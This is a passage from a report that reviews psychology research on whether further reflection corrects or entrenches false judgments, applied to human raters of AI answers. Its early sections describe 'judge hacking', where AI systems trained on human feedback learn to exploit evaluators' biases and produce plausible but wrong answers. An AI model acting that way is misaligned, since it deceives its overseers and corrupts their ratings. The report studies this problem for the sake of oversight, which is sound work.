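# Does Further Thought Undo a Manipulated Judgment or Entrench It?

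## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Psychologists disagree about what reflection does to a false belief. Some hold that people accept falsehoods because they think too little, so a slower second look tends to correct the mistake. Others hold that people reason largely to support what they already want or believe, so a second look can leave the mistake more firmly defended. Much of the research concerns political news and health rumours. The question also matters for people who judge the output of AI systems, since an employer can ask someone who has approved a bad answer to think again.

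Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator to rate answers. She reads a reply to a question about whether two medicines are safe to take together. The reply is wrong, but it is fluent and describes a mechanism in the body, and she approves it. Her supervisor then gives her an hour to reconsider, with no new documents and no hint about whether she should change her rating.

The hour can end in three ways. She may notice that the mechanism does not apply to one of the two medicines and withdraw her approval. She may reread the reply, find nothing wrong and keep her judgment. Or she may become more confident, with arguments that were not in the reply, because she spent the hour working out why it had to be right.

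With a trustworthy reference answer, the supervisor would know that the hour of further thought had not corrected the judgment in the last two cases. Without one, he has only an approval and a second approval an hour later, which is what he would also have if the reply had been correct.

### When nobody can check the answer

Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Current training methods rely on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the system learns to produce more of what they rate highly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit the evaluators' prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, a failure known as judge hacking. This can happen without anyone intending it. *AI Safety Needs Social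 Scientists* (2019) points out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best, and it could then arrive at answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. Rejecting everything a system produces would also discard its correct answers, and there would be many of these in *Confirmation bias* (2025), where the judges know that the AI system is right most of the time but not always.

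In this report, a manipulated judgment is one produced by an influence chosen for its effect on the judge and not for its bearing on the truth. A propagandist can select such an influence, and so can a training process that keeps whatever wins approval. Some definitions are narrower. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often works covertly and bypasses deliberative scrutiny. That describes many cases fairly, but it nearly settles the question in advance, because if manipulation works by bypassing deliberation, restoring deliberation sounds like the cure. The broader definition leaves open the possibility that a manipulated judgment might survive careful thought.

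If no one can check the answer, a natural fallback is to ask whether the evaluator would stand by it on reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an ideal version of this test, in which a person has had her biases pointed out, has access to all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as she likes. It suggests defining alignment by the answer she would give then. This end state is an old idea in philosophy, called reflective equilibrium. No employer can provide those conditions, but an employer can give an evaluator an hour to reconsider, which is a small step toward them.

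Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn a related idea into a formal limit on what an AI system may do to a person. Their measure $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$ is how dissatisfied the person is with the whole history of the interaction, $\tau$, when looking back with the preferences they hold at the end of it, $\theta_T$. A system's way of acting is admissible only if this dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance, a requirement they call reflective endorsement. The interaction can help to shape $\theta_T$, so a system could in principle satisfy the requirement by changing the person. Kanwal and Tran also set separate limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and on factual error in the beliefs behind them.

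Reflective endorsement, a term carried over here from preferences to single judgments, means continuing to accept a judgment after thinking it over under good conditions. By this test, an evaluator's approval is soundly her own if she would keep it after such thought, and something exploited her if she would drop it. Whether surviving reflection is good evidence of soundness depends on what reflection does to manipulated judgments, which experiments can study.

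### Intuition, deliberation and how to measure them

Dual-process theories divide thinking into two kinds. Intuition, also called Type 1 or System 1 processing, is quick and automatic, and people often don't know where its answers came from. Deliberation, or reflection (Type 2, System 2), is slow and effortful and needs working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Under these theories, either kind can produce a right or wrong answer. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, describe intuitive judgments as accurate most of the time and add that deliberation can also lead to error.

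In one common version of the theory, people answer intuitively by default and deliberate only when something prompts them to, such as a feeling of uncertainty that crosses a threshold. In the medicine case, a persuasive reply raises little doubt, so the evaluator may have approved it without deliberating. The hour gives her an outside prompt to deliberate, but no guidance on what to check.

Not everyone accepts that there are two separate systems. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, favour a model in which quick and careful decisions both rely on one basic process, fitting information into a coherent picture. In this model, deliberation checks the picture and also helps build it. Checking might expose the false mechanism to the evaluator, but building might supply the support it lacked. The dispute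 matters less for most of the experiments than it might seem to, because people can answer quickly or slowly, and with more or less effort, whatever the underlying process.

The usual measure of a person's disposition to deliberate is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short problems that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker must find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. The arithmetic is easy, but people find it hard to doubt an answer that already feels right.

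Frederick described the test as a measure of the "ability or disposition" to resist the first response, and researchers have disagreed since about which it measures. A person who writes down ten cents may lack the inclination to check, or may lack the arithmetic. Numeracy is skill in using numerical information, together with the disposition to use it, and a plain test of the skill uses sums with no tempting wrong answer. Several researchers have argued that the CRT really just measures this skill. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), a joint project by people from both sides of that argument, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Questions can have a lure without requiring arithmetic, which supports that conclusion. In an example from *Tell Us What You Really Think*, you pass the runner in second place and are now in second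 place yourself, though "first" is the answer that suggests itself.

Glöckner and Jekel point out that CRT scores correlate with general cognitive ability, that many participants have seen the original problems before, and that an experimenter sees only the answer and has to infer the thinking behind it. Someone who correctly answers "five cents" may have first been inclined to say ten and resisted, or may never have had that inclination. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a person is reflective, but rather weak evidence that they reflected on any particular judgment.

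### Three things "more reflection" can mean

People who argue that "more reflection" helps or harms may be talking about quite different things.

"Further thought" may mean being a reflective person. Studies of this trait give participants the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) or a numeracy test and compare high scorers with low scorers on some other task. People who score well on the CRT may also know more or follow different news, so a gap between the groups doesn't establish the effect of thinking harder on a given occasion.

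They may mean being given time to think. Experimenters usually manipulate this by limiting deliberation, either with a deadline or with a second task that occupies working memory. Puebla and colleagues had participants hold a five-digit number in mind while they judged a headline as true or false; in the comparison condition, participants recalled the number before the headline appeared. Such designs can support causal claims, but they compare hampered thinking with ordinary thinking, whereas the supervisor wants to know whether an hour is better than the ten minutes his evaluator has already spent. The evaluator also might not use the whole hour to think.

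Further thought can also mean being told to reason in a particular way. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked some participants to rely on reason when judging headlines and others to rely on emotion. Such an instruction changes how people think, but not necessarily for how long. Its wording could matter a great deal. An evaluator told to "look for what might be wrong with this reply" might well reach the opposite conclusion from one told to "explain why you approved this reply", even if both spend the same time reflecting.

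For an employer, these are three separate policies: hiring more reflective evaluators, giving current evaluators more time, or rewriting their instructions. Evidence that one works is at best weak evidence about the others.

### Discernment and response bias

Any of these policies can look successful for the wrong reason. An evaluator who rejects every answer will never approve a false one, but she will also reject every true one. Researchers therefore distinguish between discernment (how well a person tells true items from false ones) and response bias (a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of whether the item is true).

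The standard tool is signal detection theory, a piece of mathematics that came out of the psychology of perception. It starts from two proportions. The hit rate $H$ is the share of true items that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of false items that the same person accepts. The function $z$ converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. Puebla and colleagues give the two formulas:

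$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(FA)}{2}$$

The first, $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures discernment, and a person who is guessing scores zero. The second, $c$, measures response bias. It is negative when a person leans towards answering "true" and positive when they lean towards "false".

Suppose evaluator A accepts 80% of the true answers she sees and 40% of the false ones, while evaluator B accepts 70% and 28%. For A, $z(0.80)$ is about 0.84 and $z(0.40)$ is about −0.25, which gives a $d'$ of 1.09. For B, the corresponding values are about 0.52 and −0.58, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1.

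| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 80% | 70% |
| False answers accepted | 40% | 28% |
| Discernment, $d'$ | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| Response bias, $c$ | −0.29 | 0.03 |
| Correct overall, if half the answers are true | 70% | 71% |
| Correct overall, if nine in ten are true | 78% | 70% |

A and B are almost equally good at telling true answers from false ones. A needs less evidence to say "true", while B has almost no bias either way. Which of them makes fewer mistakes depends on how many of the answers are true. They make about the same number when half the answers are true, but A makes clearly fewer when the answers come from a system that is right nine times in ten.

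Suppose next that A and B are one person, before and after a course of reconsidering. She has become less willing to accept any answer, good or bad. She now accepts 28% of the false answers, down from 40%, but she also rejects 30% of the good ones, up from 20%. A supervisor who tracked only the false answers would report that reflection had removed nearly a third of her errors. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) object to studies that report accuracy alone, whether for all items together or only for the false ones, because that figure mixes the ability to tell good answers from false ones with the leaning toward accepting or rejecting answers in general.

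$d'$ can't be calculated when only average ratings on a scale are available. For these cases, *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) measures discernment by subtracting the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. Applied to the percentages above, this method gives 40 points for A and 42 for B, which agrees with the $d'$ result in this example.

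A leaning can also change with the item. In research on political news, experimenters establish beforehand which political side each headline favours. A headline is concordant for participants on that side and discordant for those on the other. Someone may lean towards "true" on concordant headlines and towards "false" on discordant ones while telling true from false equally well in both groups. This pattern may reflect partisanship, but Pfänder and Altay allow that people can show it without any political motive. Sultan and colleagues suggest it could arise because news favouring one's own side may be more familiar.

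$d'$ and $c$ can only be calculated from a series of judgments on questions whose correct answers are already known. The supervisor in the medicine case has one approval and no correct answer to check it against, so he has to base his expectations about the hour on experiments with other people and other questions.

### Four positions

Four competing views of reflection lead to different expectations about what further thought does to a manipulated judgment. The lazy-thinking account, which Martel and colleagues call the classical reasoning account, holds that people accept falsehoods because they do not deliberate enough. The motivated System 2 reasoning account holds that people use deliberation to defend their group's beliefs, so better reasoners are more biased. The belief-coherence account holds that deliberation brings people's assessment of a new claim into line with their existing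 beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. The fourth view is that giving reasons for a judgment can entrench it, even when someone else planted it.

These views predict different outcomes for the evaluator and her two medicines. Motivated System 2 reasoning gives little reason to expect the hour to entrench her error, because no political group has a stake in the answer. On the lazy-thinking account, she will probably correct the error if she knows enough pharmacology to see the flaw. On the belief-coherence account, the outcome depends on what she believed about the medicines before she read the reply. If giving reasons entrenches a judgment, she risks entrenching her error even with no side to defend and no earlier opinion, because she has already approved the reply and may spend the hour explaining to herself why.

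## The view that errors come from too little thought

Of the four positions, the lazy-thinking account gives the supervisor the most reason to hope that his evaluator's hour will help. Its best-known defenders are the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News?* (2019), an opinion piece for the general public, they asked whether political passion blinds the people who believe false stories or whether those people are "just intellectually lazy", and concluded that the cause is mostly laziness. Dolan (2018), in *Susceptibility to fake news is driven more by lazy thinking*, quotes Pennycook as saying that "a bit more effort might go a long way."

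Pennycook and Rand have tested this mainly on made-up political news. These stories are plainly untrue, so a careful reader has errors to find. They also flatter one party, so its supporters have a reason to want them to be true. If people ever use deliberation to protect their side, they should do it with such stories.

### How thought could expose a falsehood

A headline can feel true before the reader has thought about it. Pennycook and Rand, in *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), name several sources of that feeling. The reader may have scrolled past the story before, and a single earlier exposure raises belief even in an extremely implausible headline. She may trust the person who posted it. The headline may also make her angry. Martel and colleagues found that people told to rely on emotion believed false headlines more, but did not believe true ones more.

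On the lazy-thinking account, people who fall for a false headline stop at the feeling it gives them, while those who keep thinking compare it with what they know about the world. One headline that Pennycook and Rand showed participants in *Lazy, not biased* (2019) said that Iceland, short of men, gives immigrants $5,000 a month to marry Icelandic women. A reader might half-believe that and move on. But if she asks herself what such a scheme would cost a small country, or why she has never heard of anyone taking up the offer, she can tell from what she already knows that the story is implausible.

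So knowledge matters as much as effort. Pennycook and Rand conclude that people misjudge news because they "do not stop to reflect sufficiently on their prior knowledge", or because that knowledge is limited or wrong.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) describes how deliberation should affect belief in political headlines under this account and under its main rival, motivated System 2 reasoning.

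| Headline | Lazy thinking | Motivated System 2 reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False, concordant | Belief falls | Belief rises |
| False, discordant | Belief falls | Belief falls |
| True, concordant | Little change | Belief rises |
| True, discordant | Little change | Belief falls |

On both accounts, deliberation should lower belief in false headlines that go against the reader's politics. If a Democrat rejects a false story that flatters Republicans after further thought, that doesn't favor either account. False headlines that flatter the reader's own side are the best test, because the two accounts make opposite predictions about them.

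### Reflective people and made-up headlines

*Lazy, not biased* approached the question by comparing people. Pennycook and Rand recruited 3,446 Americans in two studies through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first, 802 people rated the accuracy of 30 headlines on a four-point scale. Half were true headlines from mainstream outlets, and half were false headlines taken from the fact-checking site Snopes. A third favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and a third had no political content. In the second study, 2,644 people rated 24 political headlines. Everyone also took a seven-item version of the CRT and said whether they would rather have Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump as president. The researchers used this preference to determine which headlines were concordant for each person.

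The table gives the correlations between CRT scores and people's judgments. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative number in the first column means that more reflective people believed their own side's false headlines less.

| | Belief in false concordant headlines | Discernment, concordant | Discernment, discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
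| Study 1, Trump supporters | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All four numbers in the first column are negative, although the smallest is too close to zero to be much evidence. They would be positive if better reasoners were better at talking themselves into their own side's falsehoods. Discernment rose with CRT scores in every group, for both kinds of headline.

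CRT scores correlated only modestly with discernment across all headlines, at 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, and so accounted for roughly 7% and 5% of the differences between people. Pennycook and Rand reply that effects of this size are typical of research on individual differences, where 0.10 counts as small and 0.30 as large. The relationship also held when they adjusted for age, gender, education and conservatism. It held when they dropped headlines that participants remembered seeing, so reflective people were not simply recognising the stories. They may still have known more about politics in general, and the lazy-thinking account requires that they used such knowledge, not merely that they had it.

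A sharper dispute concerns the word "biased" in the paper's title. Participants told true from false somewhat better when headlines favoured their own side, and Pennycook and Rand took this as evidence against partisan bias. Gawronski, in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, objects that partisan bias is a response bias, which appears in how readily people judge each side's headlines to be true rather than in how well they tell true from false.

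In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues had already reanalysed the two studies with this distinction in mind, using $d'$ for discernment and $c$ for response bias. Discernment again rose with CRT scores. But people needed less convincing to call a concordant headline true than a discordant one, and this partisan gap was about the same at every level of reflectiveness.

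Batailler and colleagues also found that reflective people had a slightly stronger overall tendency to judge headlines false, though only in the second study and in the combined data. This doesn't necessarily mean that they rejected more true headlines. The measure of this tendency, $c$, rises whenever acceptance of false headlines falls by more than acceptance of true ones grows, and Pennycook and Rand found that reflective people's belief in true headlines was mostly the same as other people's or slightly higher.

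In their reply to Gawronski, *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021), Pennycook and Rand pointed out that he had not disputed their central claims that reflection is associated with discernment whichever side a headline favours, and that a partisan difference does not prove motivated reasoning. That is fair, and the reanalysis doesn't support motivated System 2 reasoning, since the partisan gap did not widen among better reasoners. But "lazy, not biased" overstates the result, because people in these studies were both, and the more reflective ones were less lazy but no less biased.

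### Headlines that are slanted but not invented

Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, acknowledged that a blatant falsehood may leave partisans too little "intellectual wiggle room" to reason their way into believing it. They therefore also used hyperpartisan headlines, which report real events in a slanted or misleading way. One headline was that Trump had said stupid things on Fox and that prosecutors were using them against him in court less than two hours later. Trump had made an admission about his former lawyer, but the headline omitted what he had admitted.

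About half of their 1,973 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, and the rest came through Lucid, a survey service that matches its samples to the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each person saw ten false, ten hyperpartisan and ten true headlines. The researchers asked half of the participants whether they would share each headline and the other half whether it described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way", so the results on belief come from 985 people.

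More reflective people did not put more faith in their own side's hyperpartisan headlines in either party or either sample. Among Republicans, the correlation between CRT scores and acceptance of these headlines was −0.21 in the Mechanical Turk sample and −0.20 in the Lucid sample. Among Democrats, it was −0.04 and −0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. Ross and colleagues also measured how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones and from hyperpartisan ones, for each party, political slant and sample. All sixteen correlations between this ability and CRT scores were positive, ranging from 0.08 to 0.42.

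The wording of the question weakens the result for hyperpartisan headlines. Someone who believed every word about Trump and the prosecutors could still answer "no", because calling his remarks stupid is not unbiased. The correlations may partly show that reflective people notice slant, which is a different skill from resisting a false belief.

One result fits the rival account, motivated System 2 reasoning, fairly well. Among Republicans on Mechanical Turk, the more reflective were more likely to accept true headlines that favoured Republicans (0.22) and less likely to accept true headlines that favoured Democrats (−0.21), as that account predicts. But Republicans with higher CRT scores were still better at telling true headlines from false ones, because they rejected false pro-Democrat headlines even more strongly (−0.50).

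Ross and colleagues concede that this pattern is compatible with motivated reasoning among Republicans. They consider whether they happened to pick unusual headlines, but the pattern appeared in most of the individual items. They also consider libertarians, who tend to vote Republican and do well on the CRT, though that would explain the pattern only if libertarians defend their side more than other Republicans do. The Lucid sample showed the same pattern, but too weakly to count as evidence. Most of the correlations that support the lazy-thinking account were also weaker there, perhaps because CRT scores in that sample were low and varied less. They conclude that reasoning helps more than it hurts "on balance", which the evidence supports, and add that political motives probably make it ineffective in some settings.

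### Answering twice

Bago and colleagues used a two-response design, in which each person judges the same headline quickly and then again with more time to think. They could then see how extra time changed a person's judgment, which comparing reflective people with unreflective ones cannot show.

A participant first saw a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid and had to remember it. A headline then appeared, and she had seven seconds to say whether it accurately described something that had happened. People in a pre-test took seven seconds on average just to read a headline. The deadline and the memory task left her little chance to do more than go with her first impression. She then judged the same headline again with no deadline and no dots. She did this for 16 real headlines from social media, four for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. A comparison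 group judged 16 headlines once each, taking as long as they liked.

Bago and colleagues first ran the experiment on 623 people with politically neutral headlines. People told true headlines from false ones better in their second answer than in their first (b = 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.65).

The main experiment used political headlines and 1,012 people. Discernment improved again between the first and second answers (b = 0.36, interval 0.20 to 0.52), because belief in false headlines fell and belief in true ones did not. This effect is in log odds. Suppose that people in a hurry accept 60% of true headlines and 25% of false ones. If they still accept 60% of the true headlines after thinking again, an effect of 0.36 means that they now accept about 19% of the false ones.

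Motivated System 2 reasoning also predicts that deliberation will widen the partisan gap between concordant and discordant headlines, but the gap barely changed between the first answer and the second (b = 0.004). The interval runs from −0.16 to 0.17, and the partisan gap itself was only 0.21 on the same scale, so the experiment rules out a large effect of deliberation on partisanship but not a modest one. The gap also remained after people had thought again. As in the reanalysis by Batailler and colleagues, better discernment did not come with less partisanship.

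The comparison group provides further evidence against the rival account. People in a hurry believed more false headlines from both sides than people who answered once, at leisure, without the deadline or the dots. They also believed fewer true headlines that favoured the other party. Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts the opposite, because deliberation should help people explain away unwelcome truths. Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it deserves a little less weight than the others.

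The improvement could come from thinking more or from no longer being rushed. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, tested the design independently with five reasoning problems, including the bat and the ball. People asked to answer within five seconds got about 1.6 of the five right. On their second attempt, after a wait of at least ten seconds, they got about 2.1. But people who answered only once, with no time limit or delay, averaged 2.2. The second attempt made up for the effect of hurrying and added nothing beyond that. The evaluator with the two medicines was never rushed, so further thought may not bring her the improvement seen in these experiments.

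People may also seldom correct their first answers. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews research on reasoning problems in which people answer quickly and then think again, and reports that the vast majority of those who end with the analytical answer had given it the first time. Data from Bago and colleagues hint at something similar, since people with high CRT scores were already more discerning in their seven-second answers, though their advantage grew when they had more time. Some of what looks like careful thinking in the correlational studies may be good first impressions, based on knowledge people absorbed long ago.

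Finally, a second question can include an instruction. In *Reasoning about climate change*, which applied the same design to arguments about the climate, participants read that they could now take all the time they wanted "to actively reflect". People could change their answers after such a prompt because they had more time, because they were asked to reflect, or because they suspected that the experimenter expected a change. People would not know from suspicion alone which headlines to change their minds about, so suspicion is a poor explanation for better discernment. The effect of the request to reflect is harder to separate from the effect of the extra time.

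### What a first answer leaves behind

Bago and colleagues also compared the unhurried second answers with those of people who had judged each headline only once, which bears directly on the evaluator's position. Neither group had a deadline or any dots to remember when giving these answers, and the people who answered twice had seen every headline twice. One would expect their second answers to be at least as good as the other group's.

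On discordant headlines, people who answered in haste and then reconsidered believed more of the false ones and fewer of the true ones than people who answered only once. There was no such difference on concordant headlines, but the contrast between the two kinds of headline was small and only just statistically reliable (b = 0.19, interval 0.01 to 0.37). On neutral headlines, the people who answered once were again more discerning (b = 0.23, interval 0.04 to 0.41). These figures suggest that reconsidering recovered most, but not all, of the discernment lost to haste.

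Bago and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the second answer stays close to the first. Another possible explanation is that people put less effort into a question they have just answered. Mere repetition does not explain the result well, because familiarity tends to make any headline more believable, true or false, and these participants were less ready to believe true discordant ones. The effect was missing for concordant headlines. The researchers remark that there seems to be something special about those headlines, but they do not say what.

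The finding is tentative, because the second answers that Isler and Yilmaz collected were only slightly below those of people who answered once, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the evaluator resembles the people who answered twice, since her question about the medicines is politically neutral and she has already given a verdict. But she took ten minutes to reach it rather than seven seconds, and no one has shown whether a considered verdict is harder or easier to revise. If the carry-over is real, the supervisor would get more from having her spend an hour on the reply before she rates it, or from showing it to a colleague who has not yet seen it, than from asking her to review her own approval.

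### Falsehoods made to look plausible

One of Pennycook and Rand's own analyses raises the most serious doubt about extending these results to manipulated judgments. They wanted to know how reflective people recognized the false headlines. A separate group had rated how likely each of the 44 political headlines was to be true, on a scale from one to seven. Pennycook and Rand calculated how strongly CRT scores correlated with belief in each headline, then checked whether that correlation depended on the headline's plausibility.

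Reflective people believed implausible headlines less than others did, and plausible headlines more. This pattern was very strong, with a correlation of 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters, while the headline's political slant made no reliable difference. It helped reflective people judge accurately because the false headlines were mostly implausible. Pennycook and Rand suggest that people who invent stories to spread on social media sacrifice credibility to get attention.

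An influence that someone chooses for its effect on a careful judge would be different. A training process that rewards whatever evaluators approve will tend to keep answers that look right rather than outrageous ones. If reflective people rely on plausibility, they could be more likely than others to believe a well-made falsehood. The data cannot settle this, because the set had few highly plausible headlines, and among the plausible ones alone the relationship was weak (0.30) and not statistically reliable.

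Pennycook and Rand answer that reflective people rely on plausibility only where it is a good guide to the truth. People with high CRT scores are less likely to be misled by believability in logic puzzles where a believable conclusion does not follow or an unbelievable one does. That is a reasonable point, but a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, whereas a reply about drug interactions does not. A reader who cannot check the mechanism has little to go on except how plausible it sounds.

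Ross and colleagues also tested hyperpartisan headlines, which were more believable than invented stories, and the correlations were mostly weaker. Among Democrats on Mechanical Turk, the correlation between CRT scores and belief in concordant headlines shrank from −0.36 for invented stories to −0.04 for slanted ones. It also shrank in two of the other three groups. We would expect this if reflection works mainly by exposing implausible claims, although the odd wording of the question makes the comparison rough.

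Critics have raised other doubts that matter less here. Dan Kahan, the leading advocate of motivated System 2 reasoning, has suggested that hardly anyone in these studies believed the false headlines. Stafford reanalysed the raw data in *A light reanalysis of “Lazy, not biased”* and found that most participants had rated at least some false stories as accurate. Bago and colleagues accept that belief was low overall and that online panels may miss the most susceptible people, and they propose recruiting people who have actually shared misinformation. They are less concerned about the panels' politics, because their test compares concordant headlines with discordant ones, not one party with the other. Pennycook and Rand add that Mechanical Turk workers may resemble the people who encounter fake news more closely than the general public does, because they spend a lot of time online.

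Kahan also suggested that asking people to rate accuracy makes them more objective than they would be while scrolling through a news feed. This limits what the experiments can show about social media. But an evaluator's job is to rate accuracy, so in this respect the experiments resemble her work more than ordinary reading.

She may lack the knowledge that deliberation is supposed to bring in. Pennycook and Rand use this lack of knowledge to explain the awkward fact that more analytic people are sometimes further apart politically on climate change. They argue that most people have no training in climate science and so, however hard they think, do not weigh what a climate scientist would. They later extended the point to subjects on which partisan media or misinformation campaigns have distorted what people know, and said outright that reasoning may not improve accuracy there. An evaluator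 is in much the same position with her two medicines if she knows no pharmacology, or if she learned it from the system whose reply she is rating.

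## The view that reasoning ability serves group identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that once a factual belief has become a sign of membership in a group, people use whatever knowledge and skill they have to reach their group's answer. If an evaluator lacks the knowledge to catch an error on such a question, he thinks, studying the subject or passing the question to a more capable colleague would not help much. His account, called motivated System 2 reasoning, grew out of research on how wishes affect reasoning, much of it unrelated to politics.

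### Wanting an answer and needing a case for it

Kunda (1990) reviewed that research in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular conclusion. Any preference about the outcome counts as a directional goal, so a coffee drinker who hopes that coffee is safe has one.

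In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They feel objective throughout because they don't notice that they would have found different facts and rules if they had wanted a different conclusion.

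In one of her own experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Among men, coffee drinking made no such difference. The men had presumably heard the same things about coffee as the women, which suggests that the women doubted the article because they had something to lose if it was true.

People's beliefs move toward what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits", as Kunda puts it. Extraverts who were led to think that introversion is an advantage rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as much more extraverted than introverts did. People also need information they can use to support the belief they want. In several experiments, participants who expected to go on a date or work with a stranger liked that person more after learning about them. The effect did not appear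 in another experiment, where participants learned only the stranger's preferences in things like food and colours. A fluent reply that describes a mechanism gives an evaluator who would like to approve it more material to justify doing so than a bare "yes, they are safe".

Wanting to be accurate usually helps, but the timing seems to matter. Kunda describes experiments by Tetlock in which people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their judgments, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Learning it afterwards, though still before giving a judgment, made no difference. That is discouraging for the supervisor, whose request to reconsider comes after the evaluator has read the reply and rated it.

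Kunda also suspected that when people want a particular answer, wanting to be accurate as well could make them more biased, because more thorough thinking turns up more reasons to support that answer. She offered this as an intuition and said that nobody had yet seriously tried to test it.

### Harder scrutiny for the other side

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, applied Kunda's ideas to politics. They ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control with 262 students at Stony Brook University. Each student answered questions about their own position, took a 17-question test of political knowledge, and then rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, taken from interest groups and party platforms. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked the students to put their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain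 the controversy to other students.

The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The most knowledgeable third did so on both issues in both experiments, while the least knowledgeable third showed a reliable bias in only one of the four comparisons. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions also spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts on four of the arguments. They mostly attacked the ones they disagreed with, and the knowledgeable students did this most. When students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, each labeled with its source, the knowledgeable ones took 70 to 75% from their own side.

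These students' attitudes moved further apart after the experience. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, a student who started one point further along the attitude scale than another finished, on average, about 1.27 points further along, although both had read the same balanced set of arguments. Half of the students listed their thoughts before the final attitude questions and half afterwards, and the order made no difference to how far they polarized, so writing objections down did not add to the effect.

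These results fit the idea that able people think hard to defend their side. However, the test measured political knowledge rather than reasoning skill. The arguments also had no correct rating, so the faults a student found in a gun lobby's leaflet may have been real. Taber and Lodge accept that a person can reasonably trust an opinion they have thought about over an opponent's pitch. They find it harder to excuse people who avoid the other side's arguments, or whose views move further apart after they read the same material.

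Prior belief may explain these results without group loyalty. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their prior beliefs and try harder to refute them.

### Why a false belief can pay

Kahan offers an explanation for why capable people would reason like this. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe a hypothetical oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells his colleagues that he is anxious about climate change. They might well shun him. An English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax can expect much the same from her colleagues. As a single consumer and voter, neither can measurably affect the climate, so being wrong about the science does them no harm,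 but being out of step with the people around them could lose them friends or a job.

Kahan calls the resulting tendency identity-protective cognition, in which people unconsciously fit their view of the facts to the one that prevails in the groups they depend on. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, describe it as expressively rational, meaning it serves a person's interest in showing whose side they are on. But they compare its effect on society to a tragedy of the commons, because if everyone reasons this way, a country can fail to agree on facts that all its citizens need.

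The argument needs another, less obvious step to conclude that better reasoners will be more biased. Finding out what one's friends believe about guns takes no skill, and Kahan himself says that people who rely on intuition should have little trouble fitting in. He answers that skill helps with the harder cases. A skilled person can find support in technical evidence, rebut counterarguments, and see what an obscure finding implies for their group when others would miss it. That is plausible, but the incentives alone don't establish that people use their skill this way. Nor do they quite establish that people will hold the false belief, since the refinery worker could keep his job by keeping quiet.

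The account also applies to fewer questions than its reputation suggests. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts ever become badges of group identity. Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. On questions like that, Kahan and colleagues expect people who reason well to get better answers by doing so, as defenders of the lazy-thinking account would.

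Like antibiotics, the two medicines are not tied to group identity. But half of Kahan's argument still applies to the evaluator, because an error that nobody can detect has no consequences for her.

### Further apart on climate change

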